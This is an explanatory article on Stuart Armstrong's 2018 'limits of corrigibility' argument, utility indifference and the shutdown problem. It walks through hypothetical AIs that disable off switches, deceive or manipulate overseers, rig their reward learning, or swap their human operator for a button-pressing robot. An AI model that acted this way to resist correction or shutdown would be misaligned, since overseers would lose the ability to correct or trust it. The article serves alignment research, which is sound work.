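# Stuart Armstrong's argument on the limits of corrigibility

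## Corrigibility and utility indifference before the post, 2010 to early 2018

In AI safety research, an AI is corrigible if it leaves its overseers in control and helps them correct it, or at least does not hinder them. The overseers are the people entitled to correct the AI, and a correction is any change they make to its goals or behaviour, including shutting it down. In April 2018 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on the discussion site LessWrong that a powerful AI cannot be corrigible in a strong sense unless it has largely worked out human values. He reasoned that a capable AI shapes what its overseers come to want, and therefore which corrections they make.

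From 2010, Armstrong developed a family of methods called utility indifference, which aim to remove an AI's motive to interfere with its own correction.

### Why an AI with a fixed goal resists correction

Suppose an AI always picks the action with the highest expected score on a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number, but its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. In *Corrigibility*, a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that the AI has a reason to stop the programmers from correcting this mistake, even if it learns about it. The AI still chooses by U, and installing U* scores badly on U because nothing would pursue U afterwards. To prevent the change, the AI could disable the off switch or leave the programmers believing that U was what they wanted all along.

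An AI built to learn its values from people has the same problem in a less obvious form. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates it with an agent that gives equal odds to cakes and deaths being what it should value. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which is right. It has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and score half of three, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If the choice were three cakes or one death, the same agent would scheme to get the question answered. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could rig the answers, such as choosing whom to ask, catching people when they are tired, or asking leading questions.

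Soares and colleagues considered two quick repairs and rejected both. One is to make the AI uncertain about its utility function. But an AI that is sure it should maximise people's internal satisfaction, and unsure only whether opiates or stimulants do it better, will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The other is to add penalties for deception and manipulation. The AI still has a motive to change the programmers' minds, so it looks for a way to do it that the definition of "manipulation" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that never has that motive.

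### Two senses of corrigibility

The 2015 paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first released in October 2014, defines corrigibility fairly broadly. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

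The mathematics in the paper covers something much narrower, an AI with a shutdown button, and this narrow sense is the one that stuck to the 2015 paper. The authors ask for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds new agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
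5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters when designers try to meet the second by rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is too high, an AI that can't reach the button may do something alarming to get its programmers to press it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the word much more broadly. In his blog post *Corrigibility* (10 June 2017), a corrigible AI helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes. It keeps them informed, helps them clarify their own preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources and AI systems. An off switch is a small part of this, and an AI could satisfy all five shutdown conditions without volunteering any information about what it was doing.

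Christiano also proposed a different source for corrigibility. His "act-based" agents act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference that the agent be corrigible. Such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it off, without any special mechanism to balance its incentives.

From this, Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible AI will help to repair its remaining faults and so become more corrigible. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted copy of the overseer's values would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compared the usual picture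 of alignment to walking a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

The argument requires the agent to predict what the overseer would object to, and Christiano thought this was easy in the cases that matter. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person's values to predict that the person wants the robot to stop when they press "off", or doesn't want to be lied to. He held that judging whether a proposed action misleads someone is much easier than inventing a good deception, and that smarter agents would get better at it. He contrasted this with an AI that is corrigible only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, since even a slight divergence in those values would make the two adversaries. The basin also mattered to his plan of building strong AI by combining weaker agents ("amplification"). The combined system's values might drift, but it would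 keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift was large enough to break corrigibility.

Christiano called the argument "not at all formal". He granted that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that an agent which has to learn corrigible reasoning can fail wherever learning fails. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check, because he thought an AI might reinterpret a learned one once it became more intelligent. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50–50 chance of finding a clean concept that people could state in advance, but he didn't think the plan depended on it. Critics challenged the basin argument from 2018 onwards.

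### How utility indifference works

Armstrong's method, utility indifference, fits the narrow sense of corrigibility. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. An intelligent AI will neutralize the explosives, or the person, before it does anything suspicious. But if the AI counted being blown up as no worse than succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, and the detonator would still work when needed.

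One could get this by setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of turning against humanity. But that requires knowing the utility of turning against humanity, and anyone who knew it would just set it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method that works when the utility function is too complicated to understand.

He starts from an event X that may or may not happen, and groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to that point. Call one such group E. In some of its worlds, E1, the event happens; in the rest, E0, it doesn't. The AI's utility function u stays as it was in E0. In E1 a new function replaces it:

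v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Here U(E1) is the utility the AI expects if X happens, and U(E0) is the utility it expects if X doesn't, given the same history. The utility of every world in E1 changes by the same amount, so the AI still ranks those worlds in the same order. Their average utility now equals the average for E0. Because this holds for every possible history, the AI gains nothing by making X more or less likely.

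Suppose an AI expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if its overseers shut it down. With a 0.5 chance of shutdown, its expected utility is 6. If it can lower that chance to 0.1 by persuading or deceiving its overseers, its expected utility rises to 9.2, so it has an incentive of 3.2 units to try. The correction adds 8 to the utility of every shutdown outcome, subtracting the 2 the AI expects from shutdown and adding the 10 it expects from running. Its expected utility is then 10 at either chance of shutdown.

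Armstrong recommended that X be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability doesn't change whatever the AI learns. In his 2015 paper, the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event nearly always lets the signal through but otherwise blocks it. The AI gives worlds where the signal gets through the same value as worlds where it doesn't. It therefore behaves as if the signal could never get through, although it has no false belief about the wire. Armstrong thought it risky to plant false beliefs in a superintelligence and preferred to adjust its values.

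The same paper extends the method from shutdown to changes of goal. When an AI that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v instead, its score goes up by what it expected to achieve under u had the change failed, and down by what it expects to achieve under v. The AI therefore pursues only u until the switch and only v afterwards. Armstrong's short later post *Indifference and compensatory rewards* reduces the various versions to a single compensatory reward, equal to the AI's estimate of the reward it would have received under the old arrangement minus its estimate of what it will receive under the new one.

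Soares and colleagues worked with a variant that drops the random event and compensates the AI directly for the button press. They recalculate the compensation for each action because a fixed amount can become too small. For example, an AI that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than the original amount covers. They proved that, in their model, the AI will not accept any loss to its normal goal, however small, merely to change the chance that someone presses the button.

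### Riggable events and baseline policies

An event is riggable if the AI can change its probability through its choice of policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an event as unriggable if, after any history, its expected probability is the same whatever the AI does from then on. The outcome of a quantum measurement is unriggable, while the decision of a human the AI can talk to is generally riggable.

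Their example is a robot working at a concert. Half the people it meets at the door are old enough to drink, and a person's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three. The robot can hand over an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or check ID, which always gives the right answer but loses the robot 1 point. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will. If that check shows the robot decided wrongly, the human corrects the decision and the robot loses 1 point. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

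When an attendee looks under age, the robot can expect about 0.99 points from handing over a wristband, 0 from refusing and about −0.67 from checking ID. The wristband earns it 1 point at the bar unless a human catches the mistake, which happens 2 times in 300, and then it loses 1 point instead. So the robot gives everybody a wristband, averaging 0.99 points per person, against roughly 0.50 for sorting people honestly by their looks. Either reward alone would have produced sensible behaviour, and the fault appears only when one robot collects both.

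One fix is to measure against a baseline policy, a fixed course of action that the AI need not follow, such as "always check ID" in this example. The robot now earns its point at the bar if the customer *would* have had a wristband under that policy, whether or not the customer has one. Since an ID check never errs, the customer would have had a wristband only if they were old enough, and nothing the robot does at the door can change that. The table gives the expected points for each action at the door, assuming the robot then makes the best choice at the bar.

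| Action at the door | Looks under age, original reward | Looks under age, baseline reward | Looks old enough, original reward | Looks old enough, baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.327 |
| Check ID | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

With the baseline reward, the robot refuses people who look too young and admits those who look old enough. The margins are only 0.007 in each case, because the occasional human check is the only remaining difference between giving and refusing, but the large bribe is gone. The baseline would be a poor policy to carry out, averaging −1 on the original reward, but it only has to serve as a standard of comparison.

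Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this method is limited as a way for a live overseer to correct the robot. The reward now depends on what would have happened under the baseline, so the method doesn't work where people want the event to give them actual control. For that case, they propose that the robot's points at the bar count only for customers whom a human has independently checked. The robot can't cause a check, and at the door it doesn't know which customers will get one.

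### What indifference fails to secure

Indifference removes the AI's motive to interfere without giving it a motive to help. This leads to the first known fault, which is that the AI is indifferent to how bad shutdown is, because its compensation for shutdown rises whenever shutdown gets worse. *Utility indifference*, an article on the alignment research reference site Arbital, credits this argument to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, another of the 2015 authors.

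In the earlier example, suppose the AI can raise its expected utility in normal running from 10 to 10.1 by taking a shortcut that wrecks its ability to shut down safely, so that the utility of the shutdown worlds falls from 2 to −1,000. The correction grows from 8 to 1,010.1, which brings the shutdown worlds up to 10.1 as well, so the AI takes the shortcut. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own code would drop the shutdown function if that raised its expected utility in normal running even slightly.

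The 2015 paper adds that Armstrong's own version, with the random event, avoids this failure. Armstrong was more critical of his version. He conceded in *Motivated Value Selection* that the AI has no reason to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, and he wrote in *Corrigibility thoughts I* in January 2017 that indifferent agents "don't create corrigible subagents".

That post shows how much harm the gap could cause. An AI makes paperclips, and its operators are almost certain to switch it to making staples. One option gives it 100 units of paperclip value and does staples no harm. Another gives 101 but destroys the staple company and most of the rest of the world, for a staple value of −1,000,000. An indifferent AI chooses the second option because it yields more paperclip value. A general preference for keeping its options open doesn't solve the problem, since some flexible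 options are just as destructive. Armstrong concluded that the AI must care at least a little, from the start, about every goal it might later receive, and indifference removes that concern.

The second fault is that the AI in the 2015 version acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and it can exploit this. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the AI on heads and nothing on tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the coin has come up heads in every world where the button stays unpressed. So it builds the arm. An AI that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

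Treating the probability of a press as fixed at some other number doesn't help. Arbital gives an example with the probability fixed at 25% and an asteroid that is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, and then acts as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. Armstrong's random event is meant to be out of the AI's reach, which blocks this trick. But an AI that acts as if the signal on the wire will always fail would bet everything it has on that failure, at terrible odds. Soares and colleagues objected to his version because of such bets.

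They concluded that the shutdown problem was unsolved. They also doubted that the fourth and fifth conditions were compatible, since an AI that behaves exactly like a maximiser of its normal goal until the button is pressed won't use any resources to keep the button working. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. The problem remains unsolved. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found little progress since 2015 on goals that are both useful and corrigible.

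These schemes all define a correction as a physical event, such as a button press or a charge in a wire, because an event is far easier to specify than a human being. In *Corrigibility thoughts II*, Armstrong (2017) pointed out that the AI could then replace its operator with a robot that presses the button on the same occasions, since the robot's presses would still count as corrections under this definition. An AI might even do this to safeguard the button's operation, because human operators can die. Armstrong suggested only that designers define the operator properly, which he called "a very tricky challenge", secure the operator "physically and cognitively", or hope that the AI learns early on not to harm people.

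## The argument of April 2018

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (March 2018), Armstrong criticised Christiano's plan to build strong AI by combining weaker agents. As he describes it, a human works with many copies of a simple agent, a faster agent learns to imitate the whole team, and the human then works with copies of the faster one. After enough rounds, the human is deciding questions far beyond their understanding, and relies on the agents to summarise the facts and predict where each policy would lead. Armstrong compared this human to a king with all-seeing ministers. If the ministers are persuasive and share a bias, the king will endorse choices that they have in effect already made for him, even if they never conspire or lie. Armstrong thought it possible that every way of summarising the facts would change what the human wanted.

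Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, commented that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which Christiano relied on to keep the plan on course. The agents in the loop learn to help the user and keep the user in control, rather than to pass on the user's values. The hope was that an AI could learn this more easily than values, with more room for error. Wei Dai added that the advantage "may well be a mirage". Armstrong replied that he doubted the strong form of corrigibility, mainly because he had repeatedly failed to get it to work, and that he would write something more formal.

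He did so on 10 April. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, made three claims:

- Outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values. The more powerful the AI and the more long-term its decisions, the more this matters.
- Once someone has worked out human values, corrigibility adds little.
- Moderate versions of corrigibility can still be useful on the way to safe AI.

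Strong corrigibility is corrigibility that holds for powerful AIs making long-term decisions. Moderate corrigibility covers partial safeguards, which reduce manipulation without settling what counts as manipulation.

Armstrong also entered the post for a $10,000 prize that Christiano had offered for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano had already listed obstacles that might defeat the plan, including the possibility that corrigibility was incoherent. Armstrong's one-sentence summary for the contest was that strong corrigibility makes no sense without "a full understanding of human values". In the post, he is more careful and allows that less than a full understanding might be enough.

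### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong's working definition of corrigibility was "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", a phrase that Wei Dai had used in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Armstrong applied it to the example of a human assistant, the valet to an ageing billionaire.

The billionaire is writing his will and asks the valet to bring him the family photo albums to look through while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see all the pictures, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the best pictures of him on top. That would clearly be manipulation, and it's clear how the valet can avoid it without knowing who ought to inherit. He can bring a representative selection or, better still, ask the billionaire what he wants to judge his grandnephews on and choose representative pictures that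 bear on it.

Now suppose the billionaire claims to care only about whether his nephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. Gentle coaxing would get him to admit it, and the valet could then choose pictures that show both. Should the valet coax him? If the coaxing fails, should the valet take flattery into account anyway? Armstrong then supposes that the billionaire would admit the truth only if the valet used conversational techniques that most people would call very manipulative. Those techniques would then give the valet a more accurate account of what the billionaire wants. If the valet instead took him at his word, he would be acting on a description he knew was wrong.

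In another version the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime, but he is in denial about how much his mind has declined, and his picture of himself back then is badly flawed. Even with only one overseer, "keeping the user in control" could mean obeying the man as he is now, the man he was, or the man he now imagines he was. Armstrong notes that a billionaire with sound faculties but violent mood swings raises a similar question.

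The last example is the strongest. The billionaire decides to leave his money to charity instead. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him and then to help him pick the best one. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good. He could also focus on administrative costs, appeal to the billionaire's emotions, emphasise or play down loyalty to his own group, or concentrate on health, animals or development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's existing values and his views about how he should form them, because both are so undeveloped. In the example of the will, the valet could ask the billionaire for his criteria, but here the billionaire wants the valet to supply them.

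Armstrong recognised this as the familiar problem of finding a person's true values when those values are "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable". He had given evidence that real people's values are like this in an earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017). In 1950, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 66% then said the same of American journalists in the Soviet Union. When pollsters reversed the order of the questions, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. An interviewer has to ask one question first, and neither order is deceptive. Armstrong concluded in the same post that there are several ways to make such values precise, and that choosing between them is a value judgement. For example, whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values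 depends partly on whether that person wants it to.

### The argument step by step

Armstrong did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some methods of influence are clearly incorrigible, such as tricking people, threatening them, emotionally abusing them or feeding them slanted information. An AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid these. *Argued, by example.*
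2. A capable enough AI could bring a person to the same beliefs and values by gentle, agreeable means. *Assumed.*
3. So no list of forbidden methods is enough to make an AI corrigible. *Follows from step 2.*
4. So the test of corrigibility has to be the outcome, meaning what the AI has led the person to do, believe or value, compared with some idealised version of that outcome. *Assumed.*
5. To make this comparison, the AI needs a standard for where the person should end up, and finding one is most of the problem of working out human values. *The need for a standard follows from step 4. "Most" is asserted.*
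6. An AI that has the standard could simply pursue it, so corrigibility adds little. *Argued, briefly.*

The assumption about gentle persuasion comes as an "if". Armstrong imagines an AI that can convince anyone of anything in an enjoyable hour's conversation. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, had allowed it ten minutes. He pointed out there that people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute chat and a great deal wrong with brainwashing, and that for an AI the two might be the same thing. His support was that people have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, and that nobody knows how hard it is to bring such a thing about. That is thin evidence for an AI that can talk anyone into anything. But the argument can get by on much less. The order of two survey questions doubled support for the communist journalists, and no sensible list of forbidden methods would include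 asking one question before another. (The survey measured answers on the day, and a lasting change of values may be harder to produce.)

Armstrong wrote that if an AI did have such powers of persuasion, there would be no such thing as corrigible behaviour, "or, equivalently", no complete list of incorrigible behaviours. These claims are not equivalent, since people can play cards honestly even though nobody has a complete list of the ways to cheat. The assumption supports only the weaker claim that designers can't secure corrigibility by banning methods one at a time.

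From there, Armstrong moves to judging by outcome in a single sentence, without a separate argument. This step works only if methods and outcomes are the only things one could judge, and commenters soon replied that one could also judge the AI's motives.

The move also blurs the distinction between influencing a person and aiming at a result. A valet who grabs the nearest three albums may change the will as much as one who picks three to favour a nephew, and the two can't be distinguished by outcomes alone. The persuasive AI in step 2 seems to have a particular result in mind for the human. If that were the whole problem, removing the AI's preference for that result would solve it, without a theory of human values. The charity example is harder because even a valet with no preference between charities must teach something first and leave something out. The example therefore supports the argument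 better than the remark about the hour's conversation does, although Armstrong gives the remark the more prominent logical role.

He did allow that the AI could get by with less than a complete account of human values. It might work out a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for an outcome within it. Or it might work out how the person's values depend on facts it doesn't yet know. Armstrong's example is an AI that concludes the human should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. People could also forbid certain methods and keep the range of possible future values wide enough for humans to have some choice. But he held that the AI must still do "almost all the work" of establishing human values.

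He gave no reason for putting it so high, and the answer surely depends on how wide the range is. An AI needs to know far less about the billionaire to avoid leaving him with values that would horrify him than to find the single best charity for him. Armstrong concluded that making an AI strongly corrigible over the long term is one part of the larger problem of teaching it human values. If so, solving the larger problem would also solve the smaller one, but the smaller one could still be much easier.

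Armstrong had already used the redundancy argument in March, when he suggested that little would remain for amplification to do if people solved all the problems he listed. He called this the weakest and least certain part of his critique. He was less hesitant about corrigibility, writing that if the AI knows that the billionaire's true reward function is R, being corrigible seems to reduce to respecting R and not guiding the billionaire away from it. He took a similar view of feedback in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He said that, given the real human value function, human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards that function, which implies that a correction is mistaken if it conflicts with what the AI already knows.

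That is true of an AI that has the right values, but one with the wrong values may be just as confident, and corrections are meant for that case. Soares and colleagues described an AI whose programmers meant to install the function U* but installed U. That AI would also judge its overseers' corrections by U. So the second claim holds only where someone has both worked out human values and has good reason to trust that the AI has them.

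### The broader claim of August 2018

Armstrong wrote a short follow-up on 28 August 2018 about Yudkowsky's view that an AI may sometimes have no corrigible action available. He described his April example as one in which the AI had no choice but to determine the human's values through its actions. More generally, he worried that a powerful agent affects the future in many ways, "including inevitably manipulating the human", so it is hard to see how it "can remain corrigible AND still do something".

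Armstrong's August aside is broader than anything in the April text. In April, the AI had a corrigible way to fetch the photo albums, and the first claim made an exception for simple examples like that one. The difficulty grew with the AI's power and the time span of its decisions, and it came from particular requests, such as a request to be taught what to value. In August it applied to more or less anything a powerful agent does. The August wording also stretches "manipulation" to cover influence that the agent can't avoid having. Manipulation usually means illegitimate influence, so someone still has to show that unavoidable influence is illegitimate. Armstrong didn't try to, and he left the point for "a more thorough" analysis. People who summarise his position as "corrigibility breaks down" are closer to this aside than to the three claims he argued for in April.

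### Moderate corrigibility and the random walk

Armstrong noted the irony that he was himself working on techniques for a weaker kind of corrigibility. He listed four.

Indifference can remove an AI's motive to manipulate people, but only over events that designers choose in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke ended their 2017 paper hoping that research would move on to corrigibility proper, where the agent actively helps people guide it towards better rewards.

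Armstrong also suggested detecting rigging, so that designers notice when an AI can control what it is meant to be learning. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that asks a user for a secret password and benefits when the user enters the right one. If the bot can send only one fixed message, the reply is evidence of whether the user knows the password, but a bot that can send any message can tell the user the password. Armstrong thought an awareness of rigging would help with an AI that is otherwise too persuasive to trust.

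He also wanted AIs that give accurate and informative answers. Truthfulness alone isn't enough, because it is easy to manipulate people with strict truths, as he had argued in March. Still, he thought this part of the problem might be solvable, either by training on examples or by formal methods. Finally, he proposed adversarial agents that would expose any "hidden dark secrets" about an outcome. These address the separate danger that a corrigible AI may still help its user into a disaster the user hasn't foreseen.

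In Armstrong's view, none of this solves the problem in theory. Even without a motive to manipulate people, the AI still influences them through its actions, so at best its manipulation becomes "a random walk" with no goal behind it.

A random walk is a series of steps in random directions. Suppose an AI shifts a person's views by one unit in each of 100 conversations. The person moves 100 units if every push goes the same way, but typically ends up only about 10 units away if each direction is random, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. That is a large improvement, but the person still drifts, and nothing pulls them back. Armstrong's qualifier "at best" matters because an AI with no goal for the person may still have a consistent bias, like the one the king's ministers share, and its pushes will then add up.

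*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later made part of this precise. It studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. It calls the learning process unriggable if the agent's choices can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

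In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking earns 10 points and medicine 1. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask. In a simulation on a small grid, the father stands one square away and the mother two, and the agent loses 0.1 points with every move. The trained agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have given the other answer, and in those cases the shorter walk determines the child's career. The agent expects an average of 5.2 points. If the mother's answer is the correct one, as the researchers stipulated, it actually averages 2.45, while an agent that asks her averages 5.0.

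An unriggable process can also leave the agent with a motive to interfere. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Under either rule, the agent has a one-half chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process counts as unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

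Uninfluenceable processes avoid these faults, but they make it harder to correct the AI later. If an AI is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, neither the AI nor its overseers can change what the envelope says. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the overseers can still change their minds, but the AI can write the message itself. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and that to avoid this, people must settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

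Armstrong therefore saw moderate corrigibility as a temporary aid, which he compared to training wheels. He thought it could make AIs safer to use as advisers and tools while people work out an adequate account of human values and build an AI that can follow it.

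## The replies of 2018

The comments on Armstrong's April post focused on a step he had hurried over, from judging an AI by its methods to judging it by its results. Christiano thought we could instead judge an AI by what it is trying to achieve. Suppose an AI starts a conversation to make him value X. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to do that without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation was. On this view, holding the enjoyable hour-long conversation that can convince anyone of anything is incorrigible whenever the AI has that aim, even if no ban on a particular technique would rule it out.

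### Christiano's test

Christiano would ask the AI what it is trying to do. If it answered that it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him and should be conservative about influencing his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse. The AI would then change its behaviour. This is a small-scale example of the basin of attraction, since the AI has made a mistake and helps its user find and fix it.

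The AI could lie or ignore the instruction, but either would be a more blatant failure than the original one. If it gives a dishonest or unrepresentative answer, Christiano asks related questions and will probably notice that the answers are inconsistent. To keep them consistent, the AI has to coordinate many lies, which takes more sophisticated planning in a plainly wrong direction. After enough questions, either the AI is behaving corrigibly or it is going to great lengths to stop its user from understanding the situation. Christiano proposed calling an AI corrigible if it isn't doing the latter. He liked this as the start of a definition because it rests on a concrete test and leaves no borderline cases, and he thought it might work even if people usually didn't run the test.

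He was modest about the proposal and agreed with Armstrong that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would produce it. The test also assumes that the AI can report its own aims accurately, but an AI might fail to do so even if it has no wish to deceive.

Armstrong called this a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he raised two difficulties. An AI can easily mislead people with true answers, especially if manipulating them helps it reach some other goal. Armstrong wrote that if the billionaire asked an AI valet what it was trying to achieve, it could truthfully reply that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified.

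That reply lets the AI handle a single question, but perhaps not a series of them. If the billionaire then asks whether the order of the albums favours anyone, the AI must admit that it does, lie or evade the question. But he has to think to ask about the order, and the more the AI knows beyond what he knows, the less likely he is to think of the right question.

The other difficulty Armstrong raises is harder to resolve. The test doesn't help much when the AI has to determine what the user prefers, as when the billionaire asks it to teach him what makes a charity good. The AI can truthfully say that it is teaching him about charities because he asked, but that answer doesn't settle whether to start with administrative costs or with animal welfare.

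### The same advice from different motives

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded to the charity example. He thought of corrigibility as wanting to help people and being capable enough to know that letting them understand the AI's true reasoning is a good way to help, and that the AI may be wrong about what they value. On this reading, practically everything in Armstrong's list of approaches is corrigible if the AI has no ulterior motive. Steering the billionaire towards administrative costs is incorrigible if the AI does it because they make charities easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does it because it has noticed that he is very frugal. Ideally, Shah added, the AI would mention all the approaches that might convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

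The billionaire could hear the same words and choose the same charity in both cases, so the outcome can't distinguish them. If Shah is right that the cases differ in corrigibility, Armstrong was wrong to think that only outcomes were left to judge by. But even an AI with a good motive has to decide which trait to appeal to first in a man who is both frugal and tender-hearted about animals. Asking him how he would like to be convinced gives part of that decision back to him, although the AI still has to describe the options in some order.

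Shah admitted that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motivation, but he thought the problem looked tractable. He thought researchers might be able to say with high confidence, though without proof, that a particular training procedure produces an AI that is motivated to help people and not to manipulate them.

### Wei Dai's honest persuader

Wei Dai described an AI that has no bad motive and gives no misleading answers. It tells Christiano that, by its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value X, and that the question will soon matter. It offers to lay out the most important arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. Its effort to make the arguments easy to understand also happens to make them very convincing.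 Christiano can question it repeatedly, get honest answers, detect nothing wrong and end up persuaded of something false. Wei Dai thought the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of strategy.

This AI is corrigible by Christiano's definition, because it isn't deceiving anyone. Wei Dai asked whom it is corrigible to, picking up Armstrong's question about which version of the billionaire the valet should obey. If the AI is corrigible to the user as he was before the conversation, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back towards his original belief once it has talked him out of it. If it is corrigible to the user as he is now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it. In Christiano's picture of a walk along the bottom of a ravine, the AI keeps returning to the bottom, but the ravine moves whenever the user changes his mind.

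Christiano chose the current user, and agreed that this was the only way to have a basin. He also accepted that the basin moves, since the user, the AI and everything else in the world can push it. He wanted the AI to influence the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people who reflect with its help are no worse off than people who reflect without it. He wasn't hoping for an AI that made moral error impossible, since anyone who has to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong, with or without an AI. He expected a corrigible AI to follow this reasoning too, and so to be cautious about irreversible commitments and about value drift, a gradual change in a person's values that the person would not have endorsed.

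Wei Dai was not satisfied. He argued that the AI has to understand how its user wants his values to change, and that small errors in that understanding could compound into large drift. Christiano's original case for the basin relied on the AI noticing that its user would like its errors corrected. Here the error alters the user, who may then stop objecting to it, which weakens the signal for correction. Many users will also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies will determine the result. And caution about values might not work well if every other field is advancing very fast. Wei Dai wanted an AI as competent in moral philosophy as in science and persuasion, or preferably more so, and denied that he was asking for perfection.

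He then offered Christiano a compromise, which was to list explicitly the problems that corrigibility doesn't solve by itself. These were how to protect people from value drift caused by AI, what an AI should do for a user who hardly knows how he wants his values to change, and how to make an AI competent at helping with moral questions. Christiano agreed, but he gave these problems significantly lower priority than making AI corrigible. Among the problems that would remain after that, he worried more about two others. AI could give people access to destructive technologies without making them any better at coordinating, and it could help them build further AIs that existing alignment techniques don't cover.

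They also disagreed about how bad the drift would be. Christiano thought it plausible that the social changes of the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion, had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Wei Dai expected that once superintelligent AIs exist, most or all contact between people will pass through them. Christiano granted that the total effect could be larger than that of past changes, but he didn't think it would be unusually disruptive, because an aligned AI would be trying to minimise it. This reply assumes much of what Wei Dai doubted, since an AI can only hold back drift it recognises, and the honest persuader mistakes its own bias for good philosophy.

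### The superintelligent messiah

In April 2018, Christiano debated a related point with a LessWrong writer called zhukeepa, who compared a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah. The messiah sincerely wants to help his followers, is open about his intentions and listens to their criticism, but they might still happily follow him into disaster. In zhukeepa's story, an AI built to win its operators' approval ends hunger and disease and uploads people's minds into a virtual world, where they all decide to spend eternity in bliss. Nobody has considered the suffering of wild animals, and by then nobody wants the AI to disturb them with the question.

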